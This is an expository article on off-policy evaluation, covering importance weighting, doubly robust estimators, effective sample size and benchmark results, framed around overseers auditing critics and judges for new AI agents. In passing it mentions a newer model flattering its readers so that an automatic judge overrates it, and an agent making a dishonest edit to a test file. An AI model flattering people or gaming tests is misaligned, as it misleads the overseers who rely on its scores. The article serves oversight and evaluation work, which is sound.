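Suppose a developer has thousands of logged runs from last month's agent and wants to know how this month's agent would have done on the same tasks. Fresh runs may be impossible because the agent acts on real customers, or scarce because only experts can grade the results. Researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation. Last month's agent is the logging policy, π₀, and this month's is the target policy, π₁. An overseer who audits a critic trained for the new agent has the same problem, because the logs contain no returns from that agent.

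Take tasks with a single decision. One simple estimator, the direct method, averages the critic's predictions for the actions that the target policy would take:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)$$

The other simple estimator, importance sampling, ignores the critic and reweights the logged rewards. Each reward counts in proportion to how much more often the target policy takes the logged action:

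$$\rho = \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}, \qquad \text{estimate} = \text{average of } \rho\, r$$

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes the weaknesses of the critic's estimate and of reweighting. The critic's estimate has low variance, but its bias is hard to measure from the data. Reweighting is unbiased if the weights are right, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the runs.

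The doubly robust estimator starts from the critic's prediction and adds a weighted residual, meaning the gap between the logged reward and the critic's value for the logged action:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s) + \rho\left(r - \hat Q(s,a)\right)$$

To see why this works, average the correction over the actions of the logging policy. The probabilities π₀ cancel:

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\left(Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)\right) = V(s) - \hat V(s)$$

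The correction equals the critic's error on average when the weights are correct, so adding it to the critic's estimate gives the true value on average. If the critic is exact, the correction averages zero even with wrong weights, because the residual averages zero for every action.

Suppose the logs are split evenly between actions A and B, and the new policy always takes B. B's true average reward is 0.6, but the critic predicts 0.9. The correct weight is 1/0.5 = 2 for B and 0 for A. Half the logs contain B, so the doubly robust estimate is 0.9 + ½ × 2 × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.6. An overseer who wrongly believed the old policy took B 80% of the time would use a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and get 0.9 + ½ × 1.25 × (−0.3), or about 0.71.

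| Estimator | Correct weight (2) | Wrong weight (1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Critic alone, predicting 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reweighting alone | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Doubly robust, critic predicts 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Doubly robust, critic predicts 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the weights used are ρ̂, the remaining bias is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,(\rho - \hat\rho)\left(\hat Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)\right)$$

which in the example is ½ × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.11. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this formula for groups of states. Because the two errors multiply, small ones do little harm together. If every weight is within 10% of the truth and no critic value is off by more than 0.1, the bias is at most 0.01.

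The critic also reduces noise. Suppose B yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, and the overseer has 1,000 logs, about 500 of them from runs of B. With correct weights, the standard error is 0.029 for reweighting alone, 0.024 with the critic that predicts 0.9, and 0.022 with an exact critic. Averaging 500 fresh runs of B would also give a standard error of 0.022.

### From one decision to a whole run

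Jiang and Li extended the estimator to longer runs by treating each step as a single decision whose reward includes the corrected estimate for everything that follows. The calculation sets *D* to 0 after the last step of a logged run and works backwards:

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Suppose a run with two decisions ends in success, with a final reward of 1 and γ = 1. At the second decision, the critic's value is 0.80 for the state and 0.70 for the logged action, and the weight is 1.2, so *D*₂ = 0.80 + 1.2 × (1 − 0.70) = 1.16. At the first decision, the values are 0.60 for the state and 0.65 for the logged action, the reward is 0 and the weight is 0.5, so *D*₁ = 0.60 + 0.5 × (1.16 − 0.65) = 0.855. *D*₂ can be above 1, even though a chance of success can't, because results from single runs are noisy and only their average is an estimate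 of that chance.

The average is right for the same reason as before. If *D* is right on average from step *t* + 1 onward, then *r*<sub>t</sub> + γ*D*<sub>t+1</sub> averages the true Q-value of the logged action, and the one-step argument applies to step *t*. Writing the recursion out shows how the weights enter:

$$D_0 = \hat V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t\,(\rho_0\rho_1\cdots\rho_t)\left(r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

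The last bracket is close to a TD error, except that it subtracts the value of the logged action instead of the value of the state. Each bracket is multiplied by the product of all weights up to that step.

The critic and the correction need separate data. If a critic has memorised the outcomes in the logs, its residuals on those logs are near zero, so the correction is too, and the critic's bias on new runs remains. To avoid this, Jiang and Li split the logs in half, train a critic on each half, correct each critic with the half it wasn't trained on, and average the two results.

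A test of the doubly robust estimator used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill. The logs held 5,000 runs from a policy that acted at random for 100 steps. The doubly robust estimate was more accurate than reweighting for all four target policies. It was usually more accurate even when a fixed guess replaced the critic, so a poor critic can still help when the weights are known.

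Even with an exact critic, some noise remains because the weights also multiply the randomness in the environment. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can avoid this remaining noise if every state is a complete history and the estimator uses no other knowledge of the environment. Language-model agents fit this case because their state is all the text so far.

### When both ingredients are wrong

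Kang and Schafer studied missing survey answers, which pose the same problem as untried actions. They estimated a mean whose true value was 210 from samples in which about half the people hadn't answered. One model predicted the missing answers, as a critic would, and another estimated each person's probability of answering, which gave the weights. Both models used distorted versions of the right variables, but their outputs still had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models. An analyst running the usual checks would have had little reason for suspicion.

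| Method (samples of 1,000 people) | Root-mean-square error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong regression alone | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Wrong weights alone | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust, only the regression wrong | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Doubly robust, only the weights wrong | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 157.21 | 5.32 |

The method worked as intended when one model was right, but when both were wrong, it underestimated the mean by 21 on average. A few people had very small estimated probabilities of answering, so their residuals got enormous weights. The median error, which such extreme samples hardly affect, was also more than four times that of the regression alone. Some variants, such as one that made the weights add up to a fixed total, had smaller errors, but none that Kang and Schafer tried did better than the plain regression.

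An overseer who suspects that the value function and the weights are both somewhat wrong should check the largest weights before trusting the estimate. If a single run supplies a tenth of the total weight, its outcome can determine the estimate.

### Weights that multiply

Even correct weights become extreme when runs are long. If the target policy is 10% more likely than the logging policy to take each logged action, the run's weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Since weights average 1, many other runs must have weights near zero.

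The effective sample size measures how much information is left:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of run *i*. If all weights are equal, it is the number of runs. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at every step, and the logging policy takes each of them half the time. The table gives the approximate effective size of 10,000 logged runs, computed from the expected squared weight.

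| Target policy's split between the actions | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 8,200 | 3,700 |
| 60% and 40% | 4,600 | 200 |
| 70% and 30% | 510 | Below 1 |

After 100 steps, it is still easy to evaluate a slightly changed policy but practically impossible to evaluate a moderately changed one. For a language model, each token is a decision, so a 2,000-token answer has 2,000 importance weights to multiply. An overseer can shorten the product by treating a whole command as one action, but the probability of a command is still the product of its tokens' probabilities.

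*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) weights each state by how much more often the target policy visits it than the policy that collected the data, which avoids multiplying together a weight for every step. This helps with a robot that reaches similar positions by many routes, but much less with a language model, because only one sequence of tokens and observations leads to a given text. The weight for that text is then the same product of per-step weights, unless the method treats similar texts as the same state.

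### Unknown probabilities and missing actions

Computing the weights also requires the logging policy's action probabilities, which the logs often lack. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that mixes learned models with hand-written business rules. Analysts then have to estimate the probabilities from the logged actions, and errors in small probabilities distort the weights most. If an action's true probability is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.002, its weight is five times what it should be.

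*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) estimates the probabilities from clinicians' recorded decisions and raises any below 0.0001 to that value. Even with this floor, a single weight could reach about 10,000. The study also trains its evaluation critics separately from the critic that helps choose treatments. This is sensible because that critic would probably overestimate the value of the treatments it helped choose.

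Clinicians may also act on something the record omits, such as how ill a patient looks, and no weight computed from the record can correct for it. Agent logs have the same problem if a human operator approved some commands and rejected others for reasons that nobody wrote down.

A developer who runs a language model can store each token's probability as the model produces it, which is more reliable than computing the probabilities afterwards. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fed logged answers back into a clone of the model that wrote them. Every importance weight should have been 1, but the weights varied so much that the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual one.

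If the logging policy never took an action, weighting cannot correct the critic's estimate for it. In the example with A and B, if the logs contain only A, the correction is exactly zero and the estimate stays at the critic's 0.9. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that collecting more logs from the same policy then need not bring the estimate closer to the truth. The estimate for such actions is only the critic's extrapolation, and a small standard error would hide this.

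Developers can plan for later evaluation by randomising a small share of decisions. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark based on debt collection, includes two estimators that use only randomised decisions, whose probabilities are known exactly. A coding agent, for example, could choose at random between two reasonable search commands in 5% of cases. Nobody should randomise whether the agent deletes a customer's files, so the most worrying actions will stay rare in the logs.

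### What benchmarks found

The largest comparison, *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019), tested 33 methods in eight environments and compared each estimate with the average of 10,000 real runs. No method was consistently best. A hybrid called MAGIC, which uses the doubly robust correction for part of a run and the critic alone for the rest, came within 10% of the best result in 30.0% of experiments. A critic trained by fitted Q-evaluation did so in 23.7%, and the recommended form of reweighting in 4.7%.

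Doubly robust methods clearly helped when data were plentiful or when the critic couldn't represent the true values, for example because part of the state was hidden from it. They often did worse than the plain critic when the environment was random, when the evaluated policy differed a lot from the one that logged the data, or when runs were long and the logging probabilities unknown. An overseer of a language-model agent will often face all three conditions at once.

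A wider gap between the logging policy and the new policy reduced accuracy more than longer runs did. In one pair of experiments, longer runs made estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the gap made them about 100 times less accurate. On the hardest task, an Atari driving game with 1,000 steps, no critic's estimates were convincingly more accurate than the average return in the logs, which does not depend on the new policy.

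Fu and colleagues compared eight methods on simulated robots, again with known returns. No method came close to perfect accuracy. Their first set of tasks had broad data and target policies trained on that data. The second included narrower data, such as human demonstrations, and policies trained elsewhere. They report a rank correlation between estimated and true policy values of 0.69 on the first set and 0.25 on the second. On some tasks a critic greatly overestimated the value of the worst policies, the most dangerous error for someone deciding what to release.

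On the first set, critics and learned simulators did much better than reweighting. On the second, a critic had the smallest average error, but reweighting and the doubly robust estimator ranked the policies better. An overseer may therefore need one estimator to choose the safer of two agents and another to report a success rate. These rankings compare whole policies, each scored by an average over many runs, so they provide little evidence about how well the estimators would rank individual steps.

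### Language models: running is cheap, grading is expensive

A developer can usually run a new language model cheaply and lacks only people to grade its answers. In that case, an automatic judge replaces the critic and scores every answer, and the developer uses a small set of trusted labels to correct for the judge's errors.

Landesberg and Narayan studied this case with 4,961 prompts and five policies (models or instructions), one of them deliberately unhelpful. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, and a cheaper judge scored all the answers. Reweighting the logged answers ranked 47% of policy pairs correctly, about the same as chance. Generating new answers and scoring them with the calibrated judge ranked 94.4% correctly on average, and adding the doubly robust correction from the logs gave 94.1%.

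Reweighting failed even after smoothing the weights had raised the effective sample size above 80%. Smoothing stops a few logs from dominating the estimate, but it can't supply answers that the logs don't contain. When the target policy differed meaningfully from the logging policy, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were typical of the target, by a standard that 90% of the target's own answers met. An overseer should therefore check whether the logs contain enough answers typical of the target policy, as well as checking the effective sample size.

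In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) had human labels for an older model's answers but only unlabelled answers from a newer one. They explain that the doubly robust correction degenerates for long answers because nearly every weight is close to zero. The correction usually vanishes, leaving the judge's bias in place, but occasionally one huge weight makes the estimate jump.

A simpler correction gives every labelled residual the same weight. This works if the judge makes the same average error on both models. Suppose a judge overrates the old model's answers by 0.05 and the new model's by 0.20, because the new model flatters its readers more. Subtracting the old model's error of 0.05 leaves the new model's score 0.15 too high.

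Xiang and colleagues instead give more weight to labelled answers that are close in meaning to the new model's answers. The table shows the average absolute error in the estimated share of comparisons that the target wins. For the first two rows, they had to approximate the weights with a classifier because the models' probabilities were unavailable.

| Correction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet mixed with human answers | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
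|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting alone | 0.263 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Equal weights | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Weights by similarity of meaning | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

In the first column, the uncorrected judge was off by about 0.26, so even the simplest correction more than halved the error. Weighting by meaning did best here, but its advantage disappeared in two of four comparisons when simple word counts replaced the measure of meaning.

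The method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on answers with similar meanings. That is plausible for chat answers but doubtful for an agent's actions, where an honest edit to a test file and a dishonest one can differ by a single number. Xiang and colleagues also leave multi-turn interactions to later work.

For agents that take many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids importance weights by training a model of the environment on the logs and simulating the new agent in it. The estimate is then subject to errors in the simulator instead of errors in the weights. Earlier benchmarks give mixed evidence on how serious simulator errors are. Learned simulators were among the best methods on the easier tasks of Fu and colleagues, but could be among the worst direct methods in the tests by Voloshin and colleagues.

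### Auditing a critic by groups

The correction term is useful in its own right, because it estimates the critic's average error. In the example with A and B, a correction of −0.3 means that the critic overrates the new policy's choice by 0.3. The overseer can start the recursion at any logged state and average over any group of states:

$$\text{estimated bias in group } g = \text{average over } g \text{ of } \left(\hat V(s_t) - D_t\right)$$

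Suppose the logs contain 400 states in which the old agent was about to edit a test file. The critic for the new agent gives them an average value of 0.80, but their corrected values average 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The critic therefore overestimates the average value of these states by about 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.35. Such an audit is more precise for states near the end of a run, because there are fewer weights left to multiply. It describes the states the old agent visited, which may differ from those the new one will reach.

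The overseer should choose the groups before looking at the results. Fifty groups tested at the 5% level will produce two or three false alarms on average, even if the critic is exact.

An overseer who reads the current agent's logs usually has data from the same policy that the critic describes. Every weight is then 1, and the estimated bias is the average prediction minus the average return on held-out runs. This is an ordinary residual check, which requires neither a doubly robust estimator nor logging probabilities.

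The mean residual can reveal a failure that a ranking would miss. Landesberg and Narayan test it separately for each policy, using a few trusted labels. For the unhelpful policy, the true scores were on average 0.31 lower than the calibrated judge's predictions, while the calibration held for the other policies. After such a result, they recommend recalibrating or declining to report a level.

Van der Laan and Kallus group states by the critic's own value. Their test, Bellman calibration, asks whether states that share a predicted value have the right average one step later:

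$$\hat V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\left[r + \gamma \hat V(s') \mid \hat V(s)\right]$$

This test estimates the right-hand side with doubly robust targets, so the logs can come from another policy. Each target uses only one importance weight, which makes the test much less variable than one that multiplies weights over a whole run. Like other one-step checks, however, it barely detects a constant offset in the learned values. Finished runs are better for finding such an offset when the weights are stable enough to use them.

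The same data can correct the critic. Van der Laan and Kallus's procedure replaces each predicted value with a better one, for instance by changing every 0.7 to 0.6. They stress that this can't restore information missing from the original prediction.

An overseer might also want to choose between several critics for a policy that has never run. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid squared TD errors, which luck makes unreliable for this purpose. They multiply the one-step errors of critic *i* by its disagreement with a rival *j* and average the result:

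$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \left(\hat Q_i - \hat Q_j\right)(s_t,a_t)\,\left[\hat Q_i(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma \hat V_i(s_{t+1})\right]$$

An exact critic's score averages zero against every rival, because random variation averages out before anything is squared. A large average means that the critic is inconsistent where it disagrees with the rival. The method subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement and picks the critic whose worst remaining score is lowest. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, it often chose a better critic than an earlier tournament method did. It can still miss disagreements about rare states if those states are absent from the validation logs.

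### Why averages can't certify a ranking

A group's average error can be zero even when every value in it is wrong, as with the critic that gave 0.5 to both Python and Fortran projects. Van der Laan and Kallus similarly call Bellman calibration a minimal requirement, not a guarantee of accuracy.

Smaller groups would reveal more, but the smallest possible group is a single step with one logged outcome. That outcome is far too noisy to check the value estimate for that step, and a large weight makes it noisier.

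Even with only one outcome per step, the overseer can check whether the critic's values are right on average for the steps at the top of an anomaly ranking. Suppose the 200 steps with the largest drops in value have a mean predicted value of 0.25 after the step, but 45% of those runs succeed. The critic's predictions for the flagged states were too low on average, so the ranking overstates the damage.

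The overseer can't test the values before the step with these runs alone. They were selected because of what the agent did next, so their outcomes should fall short of the earlier prediction even if the critic is exact. In the bug-fixing example, the value before the deletion is correctly 0.70, but only 25% of the runs with a deletion succeed. To test the 0.70, the overseer has to include the runs in which the agent left the file alone.
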